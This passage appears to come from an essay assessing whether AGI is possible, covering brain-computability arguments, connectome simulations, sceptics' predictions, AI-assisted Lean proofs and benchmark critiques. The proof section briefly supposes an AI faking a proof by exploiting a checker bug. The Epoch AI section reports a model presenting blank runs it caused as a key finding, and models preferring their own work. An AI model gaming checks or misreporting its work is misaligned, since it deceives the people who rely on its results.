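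Limited supplies of power and money will probably be the first things to slow the growth of AI computing. If the computing used for training kept growing 3.6 times a year, it would increase about 600-fold in five years. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell processors draws about 200 megawatts, so a cluster with 600 times the computing power would need 120 gigawatts if chips were no better than today's. In autumn 2026 SemiAnalysis (2026) counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction worldwide and expected 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027. It called a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to American data-centre construction in 2028.

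So the present rate of growth can't continue for long, as Dettmers says. But 50 gigawatts could power about 25 million Blackwell processors, enough to run a dozen systems even at his earlier estimate of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP a second. With enough memory, the same processors could run more than ten million systems at Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup>. A shortage of power would delay AGI if training it takes far more computing than these data centres can supply, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much computing the training will take.

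## The argument that a brain can be computed

Estimates of the brain's computing power assume that a computer could do the brain's work at all. The usual argument for this comes from physics:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as anyone needs.
3. How intelligently a person behaves depends on what the brain does with the signals it receives.
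4. So some program, given the same kinds of signals, would behave as intelligently as a person.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out a fuller version of the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010). His premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will become able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be a human-level AI. He defines emulation as simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. In this argument he judges intelligence by behaviour alone, as Turing's test does, so Searle's doubts about whether a program understands anything don't affect the conclusion.

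Chalmers concludes that human-level AI will arrive within centuries unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate action prevents it. This forecast goes further than step 4, because a suitable program could exist in the mathematical sense without anyone ever being able to write it.

Someone could reject step 1 by arguing that a non-physical mind influences the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects behavior. He doesn't consider the question entirely settled. Hormones and posture also affect thinking, so step 3 may seem to neglect the body. But a simulation could include the body, which is also a finite physical system. Most of the dispute is about step 2.

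### From clerks to physical systems

The Church-Turing thesis can't support step 2, because it covers only what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Copeland, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis, shows that well-known philosophers have missed this. Searle wrote that it follows trivially from the thesis that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that Turing's results imply that a standard computer with the right program and enough memory and time can produce any systematic pattern of responses.

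Copeland replies that one of Turing's results implies the opposite, since no Turing machine can solve the halting problem. If an accurate description of the brain required an uncomputable function, such as the one that solves the halting problem, no ordinary computer could simulate the brain exactly. Copeland considers it an open question whether a completed neuroscience will need uncomputable functions.

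Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, also finds that the main arguments for a computational mind based on the Church–Turing thesis are unsound. He treats the claim that inner computations explain our mental abilities as an empirical hypothesis. The argument from physics doesn't depend on that hypothesis. A computer can simulate a hurricane although a hurricane doesn't compute anything, and it might simulate a brain whether or not the brain computes anything.

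Step 2 instead needs a claim about physics. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, proposed that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This claim is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Deutsch counted a simulation as perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original. A machine operates by finite means if it works in steps, each step involves only a finite part of the machine, and the rule for each step has a finite description.

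The principle is a claim about the laws of nature, and Deutsch compared its status to that of the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, because an experimenter would have to rule out infinitely many programs. But physicists would have to give up the principle if a well-tested physical theory contradicted it. Deutsch saw nothing paradoxical in a theory that allowed a device to solve the halting problem. He argued that even addition is computable only because the laws of physics happen to permit machines that add.

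Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?*, distinguish three physical claims of increasing strength:

- **Modest:** A Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing device can compute.
- **Bold:** A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen degree of accuracy.
- **Super-bold:** A Turing machine can calculate every aspect of the behaviour of every physical system, including the answers to questions about its unlimited future.

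According to Copeland and Shagrir, nobody knows whether any of these claims is true. They find "not a shred of evidence" that even the super-bold claim is false in the actual universe, but they think it would be premature to assert that it is true.

Step 2 is the bold claim, but it only has to be true of brains, so some counterexamples don't affect the argument. For example, the mathematician István Németi and his colleagues have described a setup in which a computer stays on Earth while an observer flies into a rotating black hole. Gravity would distort time so much that the observer could receive, within an hour, a signal sent at any point in the computer's endless future, which would let the pair solve the halting problem. If anyone could build such a machine, all three claims would be false, but a brain could still be computable.

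### Continuous quantities, quantum physics and chaos

The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane can take any value within a range, while a computer stores each value to a limited number of digits. Deutsch pointed out that for this reason a Turing machine can approximate a continuous system in classical physics but cannot simulate it perfectly.

An approximation is enough if the missing digits make no difference to how well the brain works. Suppose a cell's voltage varies within a 100-millivolt range, and random noise constantly shifts it by about a tenth of a millivolt. Ten binary digits can divide that range into 1,024 levels about a tenth of a millivolt apart. Any further digits would mostly record noise, so a brain that relied on them would be relying mostly on random changes.

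In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a theoretical exception, showing that a wave obeying a standard equation of physics can start in a computable state and develop in a way that no Turing machine can calculate. Copeland and Shagrir note that it is still unknown whether the starting conditions are physically possible. To use this as an objection to AGI, a sceptic would have to show that the brain contains such a wave and uses it to think.

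Quantum systems are hard to simulate on ordinary computers. An exact description of *n* particles that can each be in two states generally takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers. For 300 particles this is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer avoids this problem by using quantum states to represent quantum states. Deutsch argued that, as far as anyone knew at the time, a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate every real finite system. But he also showed that it can't compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine can't. If the brain depended on large-scale quantum effects, ordinary computers might be far too slow to simulate it, but the task would still be computable.

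Some questions about quantum systems are undecidable. In 2015 Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next one up. Their proof uses highly artificial materials. Copeland and Shagrir explain that the result threatens the super-bold claim but not the bold one, because a computer may still be able to simulate everything such a material does. Similarly, a computer can run a program even if no one knows whether it will ever stop, and simulating a brain only requires computing each next step.

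Chaos limits prediction in a different way. Turing remarked in 1950 that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. If errors double every second, each second of accurate simulation needs one more binary digit in the starting values. Any computer can store the 3,600 extra digits needed for an hour, but no instrument could measure them. So if a brain is strongly chaotic, nobody will ever be able to calculate exactly what it will do an hour from now.

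A program doesn't have to go through the same sequence of states as a particular brain to be intelligent. If a woman had sat slightly further to the left at breakfast, her brain, if chaotic, would have gone through different states all day, but she would have been just as intelligent. A simulation that starts with slightly inaccurate voltages will soon stop matching the original brain, but it can remain equally capable. Turing's reply about the differential analyser uses the same reasoning.

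This reply covers small, random errors. A systematic mistake, such as treating cells that quiet their neighbours as cells that excite them, could ruin the simulation no matter how many digits it used.

### Three objections to the argument from physics

Landgrebe and Smith reject the whole argument. They point out that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that modern physics provides only very incomplete models of nature, which mostly apply to artificial or idealised situations.

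This is the only one of Landgrebe and Smith's objections that concerns possibility in principle, and they are right that the principle is unproved. But they concede that a complex system's dynamics would be computable once known, and the argument relies on the principle only for that. Anyone who accepts that the brain is physical but rejects step 2 has to suppose that the brain contains some process no computer can even approximate. Penrose supposes this, but Landgrebe and Smith don't. The incompleteness of physical models is a limit on what people know, not on what a computer could do with better models.

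Their next objection is that nobody can obtain the information a simulation would need. In quantum mechanics, the state of a closed system after a time *t* is its present state multiplied by

*U*(*t*) = *e*<sup>−*iHt*/ħ</sup>

Here *H* is the Hamiltonian, which encodes the system's energies and therefore how its parts affect one another; *i* is the square root of −1; and ħ is a constant of nature. Using this equation for a brain would require knowing *H* and the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles. The calculation would also have to include the surroundings, because the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with them.

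Nobody will ever measure all that, but the difficulty is practical, so it doesn't affect step 4. It does count heavily against Chalmers's forecast. He supports his premise that people will become able to emulate the brain partly by arguing that a computer can simulate microscopic processes as closely as anyone likes, but even if that is true, it doesn't provide the data.

An emulation may need far less detail than a complete quantum state. The particles in a person's brain never return to an earlier arrangement, and drinking a cup of coffee alters a vast number of them, but the person remains intelligent. So intelligence probably depends on much coarser features of the brain, though nobody knows how much coarser.

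Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. That is true, but a human brain also goes through only one history and can't predict an open environment either. A simulated brain connected to cameras and microphones could keep taking in new information, as people do.

### What a neural network can represent

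Another argument for the possibility of AGI starts from neural networks instead of physics. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. It applies to networks with a single layer of units between the input and the output. Landgrebe and Smith give a general version. Take any continuous function *f*, any closed and bounded set of inputs *K*, and any permitted error ε above zero. There is then a network *g* such that

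|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < ε for every *x* in *K*, where *g*(*x*) = *C*·σ(*Ax* + *b*)

*A*, *b* and *C* are lists or tables of adjustable numbers, and σ is a fixed function that every unit applies to its input. The theorem holds for any continuous σ that isn't a polynomial.

For example, let σ(*z*) equal *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The following network has four units and approximates *x*<sup>2</sup> for inputs between 0 and 1:

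*g*(*x*) = 0.25σ(*x*) + 0.5σ(*x* − 0.25) + 0.5σ(*x* − 0.5) + 0.5σ(*x* − 0.75)

The network's graph consists of four straight pieces that follow the curve, with an error of at most 1/64, or about 0.016. A similar network with 100 units has an error of at most 1/40,000. The argument is that if intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from inputs to outputs, some network can approximate it too.

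The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right numbers. In the example, we can find them with simple algebra because the target has a known formula, but we have no such formula for human conversation. Landgrebe and Smith are right to stress this gap. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size will be enough. If each of 100 inputs were divided into four ranges, and the network needed separate units for every combination of ranges, it would need more than 10<sup>60</sup> units.

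They also note that the guarantee covers only a bounded set of inputs. When *x* is 10, the four-unit network gives 16.75 instead of 100.

Their remaining criticism is that the theorem assumes a stable function to approximate, while people and their surroundings keep changing. A person may answer the same question differently on two days. But the function can map the brain's present state and incoming signals to its next state, rather than questions directly to answers, and the laws governing that step can stay the same while the person's behaviour changes. A computer's processor likewise follows the same rules while the contents of its memory change.

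Landgrebe and Smith accept that the capacity of networks to represent functions "is not the bottleneck", and the theorem establishes little more than that capacity. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, and nobody takes his result as evidence that AGI is near.

### A worm with 302 nerve cells

Simulations of small animals test step 2 in practice. Researchers start with a connectome, a map of an animal's nerve cells and the connections between them. They add rules for how the cells respond to signals, then compare the simulation with the living animal.

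*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal causes. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing. AGI does not require either a simulation or an emulation of a brain.

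The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* should have the easiest nervous system to simulate, because the adult hermaphrodite has only 302 nerve cells and biologists have identified all of them. But *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that BAAIWorm, a recent model with a simulated body, covers only 136 of these cells. These cells belong to circuits for sensing and movement, so the model reproduces only one kind of behaviour.

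The difficulty is missing data, not computing power. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), which describes a simulation of part of the worm's nervous system on a specialised chip, lists the lack of complete biological data among the central barriers to simulating nervous systems in general. A wiring diagram shows which cells are connected, but not how strongly or quickly each one responds.

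Recordings could supply some of what is missing. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model, trained on recordings of worms, that can predict their movements from the activity of their nerve cells. But each experiment recorded only some of the cells, so the researchers had to simplify the model and concentrate on cells involved in crawling forwards, reversing and turning. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has simultaneously recorded every spike from more than 90% of the nerve cells in any animal.

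The worm is therefore good evidence for Chomsky's complaint that a complete wiring diagram has not let anyone predict the animal's behavior. It is weaker evidence that prediction is impossible, because the models still lack information that biologists know how to look for.

### A fruit fly with its wiring and no training

Models of the fruit fly are much larger and have made successful predictions. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly's brain with 127,400 nerve cells and more than 50 million connections. Each simulated cell is very simple. Incoming signals raise or lower its voltage, which leaks back towards a resting level, and the cell fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. The researchers adjusted only one number, the strength of a connection, so that a taste of sugar would activate the cell that extends the fly's mouthparts.

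Researchers then used the model to predict which cells would make a fly feed or groom itself, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions, as Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. This is better evidence than a lifelike animation because the experiments could have proved the predictions wrong.

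In October 2026 Minnick and colleagues extended the approach to the brain and nerve cord together. Their network has 172,433 cells and 35.7 million synapses, all from a map of one adult female, and it keeps the earlier model's settings. They first tested 15 pathways whose effects biologists already knew, and wrote down before each test what would count as success. As a control, they repeated every test on a network rewired so that each cell had the same number of connections but different partners.

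Seven pathways passed. In one, sugar activated the mouthparts and a bitter taste suppressed the response, although the researchers had expected the suppression to fail. Some failures had clear causes. For example, the cell that triggers a fly's emergency take-off could not activate the muscle's motor cell, because the map doesn't record an electrical connection that the two cells also share in a real fly. When the researchers added this connection by hand, the pathway worked.

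They then connected the network to a simulated body and released it in nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour, many of them behind walls. Over 20 runs in each arena, the results were:

| Version of the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Original wiring | 95% |
| Rewired at random, with the same number of connections per cell | 18% |
| Without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells | 11% |
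| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |

The comparison shows the real wiring mattered. When the researchers switched off the fly's senses and replayed the original fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, the fly reached only 2% of the sources in an average arena. So the original fly was responding to its surroundings and not just repeating a fixed route.

The 95% figure overstates what the network achieved. A rule written by the researchers set the turning direction by comparing the odour on the left and right. The network supplied a score for how attractive the odour was, and signals that affected walking and avoiding walls. In a separate arena with three sources, flies without the mushroom body reached none of them. When the researchers replaced the missing score with a constant, all 20 flies reached all three. In that test, a fixed number could therefore replace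 the mushroom body's contribution to finding food.

The test of learning also had mixed results. The researchers paired an odour with a simulated punishment signal that weakened certain connections, as happens in real flies. Before this training every simulated fly reached the odour, and afterwards none did. But punishment without the odour had the same effect, so the flies had not learned to associate the two. In the model, about two thirds of the cells that represent smells fired constantly, whereas in a real fly only 5 to 10% respond to an odour. One group of connections produced far too much excitation. When the researchers reduced those connections to 15% of their original strength, the flies learned to avoid the odour only if it had been paired with punishment.

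Extra digits can't repair this kind of systematic mistake. But Minnick and colleagues found and corrected this one, which suggests that a missing model is sometimes a problem engineers can work on rather than a permanent barrier.

An accurate body can also make a poor brain model look good. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a network that is structured according to the fly's connectome and controls a simulated fly's movement. Such a system can perform much better than an untrained one, but training makes it hard to tell how much the connectome contributes. Minnick and colleagues cite a case in which other researchers connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly.

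### From a fly to a person

A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, roughly 500,000 times as many as this fly model. Zanichelli and colleagues report that mapping a nerve cell cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping every cell in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human cells are larger and more complicated than those of a young fish. Computers have already run simplified simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but without a real person's wiring.

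Size is one of several obstacles. Zanichelli and colleagues write that existing models are severely short of data, and that very few datasets include both the wiring and the activity of the same individual's brain. Researchers also don't know which biological details matter. For example, most models leave out chemicals that change how whole groups of cells behave, though these may be essential. The fly experiments can help to show which details matter, because researchers can add them one at a time and see whether the behaviour improves.

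Successful insect models support the claim that computers can simulate nervous systems, but they don't prove the same method will work for people. Flies don't hold conversations or prove theorems, so someone who thinks human thought needs an additional, non-computable process could accept every result about flies. That person would still have to explain where the process enters, since human nerve cells also work by exchanging electrical and chemical signals.

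### Possibility without a date or a method

Chalmers also offers an argument that doesn't involve copying a brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. A critic could answer that evolution was extraordinarily lucky or that its history was too complicated to repeat. The argument also doesn't show what kind of machine would be needed.

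If the premises of the argument from physics are true, some program could match human intelligence, though nobody may know how to find it or have a computer fast enough to run it. The premises are well supported but not proved, and the case for them was already strong when Turing wrote in 1950. The conclusion does not depend on how soon the first AGI is built.

In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He based those estimates on his view of the field's progress, including its long history of disappointments, and not on the emulation argument. He acknowledged that the argument doesn't show how anyone will first achieve AI. He listed brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as possible routes, and doubted only that the last would succeed.

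Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The leading AI companies are instead training networks that don't copy any brain, so whether that work succeeds will depend on things the argument from physics doesn't cover.

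## What the arguments predicted and what machines have done

Sceptics have predicted what computers will not do since the 1960s, so some of their claims are old enough to check. Hubert Dreyfus, whose tradition Landgrebe and Smith continue, is the most useful precedent. He was right about the methods of his day but too pessimistic about what computers could do.

### Dreyfus and symbolic AI

In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made three predictions for 1967:

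- A computer would be world chess champion.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

Dreyfus attacked such forecasts in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and he was right that they would fail. No computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997. Machines have proved important theorems by now, but most psychologists still don't write their theories as programs.

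Dreyfus's explanation was that symbolic AI, the approach researchers used at the time, captures only "knowing that", the step-by-step reasoning people use when they are stuck. Symbolic AI meant writing down facts as symbols and supplying rules for manipulating them. Most skill, he argued, is "knowing how", as when someone recognises a face, drives to work or finds the right thing to say. An experienced person does these things by sizing up the situation, without going through the options. Dreyfus thought this ability depends on goals, bodily experience and culture, most of which people never put into words, so nobody could turn it into rules.

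This explanation has held up well. The systems that now recognise faces and hold conversations learned to do so from examples, and Norvig's switch from logical rules to probabilities fits the explanation too.

Dreyfus's broader claim has held up less well. He held that AI needed at least one of four assumptions to be true, including that the mind works by formal rules and that people can formalise all knowledge. A neural network follows formal rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not for recognising faces, so a machine can have some know-how that nobody has formalised. Dreyfus also suggested in 1965 that AI would soon reach its limits. In 2007 he said, "I figure I won and it's over". He had won the argument about symbolic AI, but in 2012 a neural network succeeded on the ImageNet image-recognition test.

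Critics also blamed Hubert Dreyfus for things he hadn't said. He had remarked that no computer could yet play decent chess, and they were delighted when he lost a game to a program called Mac Hack. He protested that he had not said a computer would never play chess.

### Predictions that could fail

A prediction is testable if it is about something people could observe a machine doing. The table lists what each argument rules out or implies, and the status of each prediction in late 2026.

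| Source of the argument | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chomsky and colleagues | Programs like ChatGPT will not surpass human insight, because they cannot explain anything | No agreed test of explanation; mixed results on impossible languages |
| Pinker | No singularity, ever; larger versions of GPT-3 would probably keep making silly blunders | The first has no deadline; later models avoided many of the blunders |
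| Lucas | No machine can produce its own Gödel sentence as true | Compatible with any performance on ordinary tasks |
| Penrose | A computer cannot have mathematical understanding | Wrong if it means that computers cannot find deep proofs |
| Dean and Naibo | AI will not make it substantially easier to settle open questions in mathematics | Wrong within two years |
| Theorems about uncomputable problems | No program can solve the halting problem or calculate AIXI's actions | True, but people can't do these things either |
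| Van Rooij and colleagues | AI built in the next few decades will be a decoy at best, and careful tests will expose it | Testable only if they specify the tests in advance |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Machines will fail constantly renewed tests, because they cannot handle what was absent from their training | Wrong for much of mathematics; open for ordinary work |
| Roli and colleagues | Algorithms cannot discover truly new uses for objects | Hard to test, because they can trace any success to facts the program already had |
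| Dettmers | Scaling up will stop paying off by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| The argument from physics | Some program could match human intelligence | No deadline |

One success would refute the claim that machines will never do something, but no number of failures could confirm it. Conversely, a working AGI would confirm the conclusion of the argument from physics, but its defenders can answer any failure by saying that nobody has found the right program yet. Records of what machines have done are therefore most useful against specific claims about what machines cannot do, such as Dean and Naibo's about mathematics.

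### A machine's proof about the limits of calculation

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Linford (2026) reports in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* that Anthropic credited the proof to one of its Claude models. OpenAI released another AI-written proof soon afterwards.

VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and it had been an open problem since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the first row is 3, 1 and the second row is 2, 4, the determinant is 3 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 10 and the permanent is 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14. In larger tables, the permanent is the sum of every product that takes one number from each row and each column. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half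 of them.

A table with 20 rows and 20 columns has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, Gaussian elimination, which computes it with a few thousand multiplications. The theorem shows that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in the table's size.

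The result is an impossibility theorem of the kind that sceptics cite, and it limits people and machines equally.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). For example, a standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, which is about 130 more than the actual 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error at a million is at most about 550. As primes are counted up to larger numbers, this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

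Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026, as about 17 million lines of Lean. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) says Alpöge published no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Six days later, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines.

Nobody could have checked the original by reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers certified it within a day. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They confirmed four things:

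1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

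Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 parts of the library compiled without errors and that its main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

An AI could have faked the proof by exploiting a bug in Lean's checking programs instead of doing the mathematics. People found a number of such bugs in 2026, and some worried that an AI might use one. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has never seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to. He still wrote a new checker, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes standard set theory, which mathematicians already rely on. By Gödel's second theorem, a guarantee of this kind has to assume something.

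By Alpöge's account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months. It shows what a model can do with an expert's help, but not that the model could have done the same alone.

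Other results are better evidence about models working alone. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. Few of the problems were as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, but Dean and Naibo's prediction was about open questions in general.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small game-like environments without instructions. The player has to find out by trial and error how each one works and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

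Even higher scores have to be compared with care because the test setups differed. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9% for the model, which was released in September. The software company MindStudio explains that OpenAI used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next, while the older models in its chart had run under less favourable conditions. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one.

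The adapter is fair, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But because the 99.9% score relied on it, only the 79% score can be compared with the score of under 1% in March. According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team called Astra's result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it did not prove general intelligence.

Models have also improved quickly at commercial games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The cards and opponents change each run, so a player can't win by memorising moves.

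These scores count against the idea that machines can cope only with what they have already seen. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that games, like mathematics, have fixed rules. Developers can also train their models on similar games. A score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows how well a model can learn unfamiliar games, but may not show how well it would cope with an unfamiliar office.

### What Landgrebe and Smith find wrong with benchmarks

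Landgrebe and Smith argue that high scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, are poor evidence of general ability, mainly because answers leak, some questions are faulty, and developers optimise for the score.

They illustrate the first two with SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing test that Dettmers used, which became a standard part of AI companies' announcements. The best systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting the results. It had found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that those solutions were in their training data.

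Leaks can raise a score considerably. Suppose a model can solve half the problems on a test without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 40% of the test. It will get that 40% right and half of the remaining 60%, for a score of 70% instead of 50%.

Landgrebe and Smith compare SWE-bench Verified with a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, built from code that was not publicly available. Leading models scored about 23% on the new test at its release, while comparable models scored above 70% on the old one. But Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new test also has longer and harder problems, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from leaks.

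Faulty questions usually have the opposite effect and make scores too low. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, so the model was better than its score suggested. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board after the research group Epoch AI corrected its difficult mathematics test, although the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. Faulty tests are therefore a reason to distrust scores, but not to assume that machines are less capable than their scores suggest.

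Optimising for a score is harder to detect. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points, the best score will be about 19 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith connect this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. They also cite evidence that AI models grading other models give higher marks to long answers and answers with citations, whether or not the answers are correct.

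These criticisms are mostly sound, but they can't establish that AGI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith agree, and call it a mistake to conclude that the failures of benchmarks vindicate their thesis. A model may be able to do software engineering even if a bad test can't prove it. They also accept that models make progress on tests that are harder to contaminate, though they call it more modest.

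### Results that escape the criticism

Leaked answers can't explain the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, because there were no answers to leak. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof, so he and Claude could not have picked an easier version. Optimisation isn't a worry either when the target is a valid proof, because the only way to reach it without cheating is to prove the theorem, and the checks on Lean are there to rule out cheating.

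But famous proofs don't measure reliability, because companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely publish a full list of the ones they attempted. A model that solved only one in every 100 open problems it attempted could still produce many impressive announcements.

Some tests that don't involve famous theorems also avoid the problem of leaks, and AI has done worse on them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to invent a better way to train AI models. The researchers compared the agents' methods with one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best method achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 70, the agents'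 method would have raised it to 53.

This is only one invention, and it may be too good to be a fair standard for a typical researcher. Still, the agents were working in a field where their makers have strong reasons to train them well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a broader assessment in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to its full title, those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

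### Epoch AI's test of ordinary work

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The models had to find the relevant background and use software tools, as an employee would. Graders scored the results against a list of the requirements they would apply to human work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand over the task to a model.

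In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November Epoch AI tested six models again, including newer ones from both companies. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

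An average of 82% is compatible with complete failure because a good employee has to meet all the requirements. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. It would need a 93% chance on each to meet all ten half the time. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, and Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have earned their points on the easier ones.

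The failures were often failures of judgment:

- GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities.
- Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and produced a cluttered chart. A human designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.
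- In the November round, models doing research reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

Models do better where someone can specify the task, as in coding and data analysis, and worse where the task requires a sense of what matters. Dreyfus would have expected this pattern. The results in mathematics also fit it, since a program can check the answers there. Nobody has a program that can check whether a chart is too cluttered for its readers.

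The results also support part of the complaint about benchmarks. Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the index but was well behind Fable 5.2 on the work tasks. So the work requires something that the index doesn't measure well.

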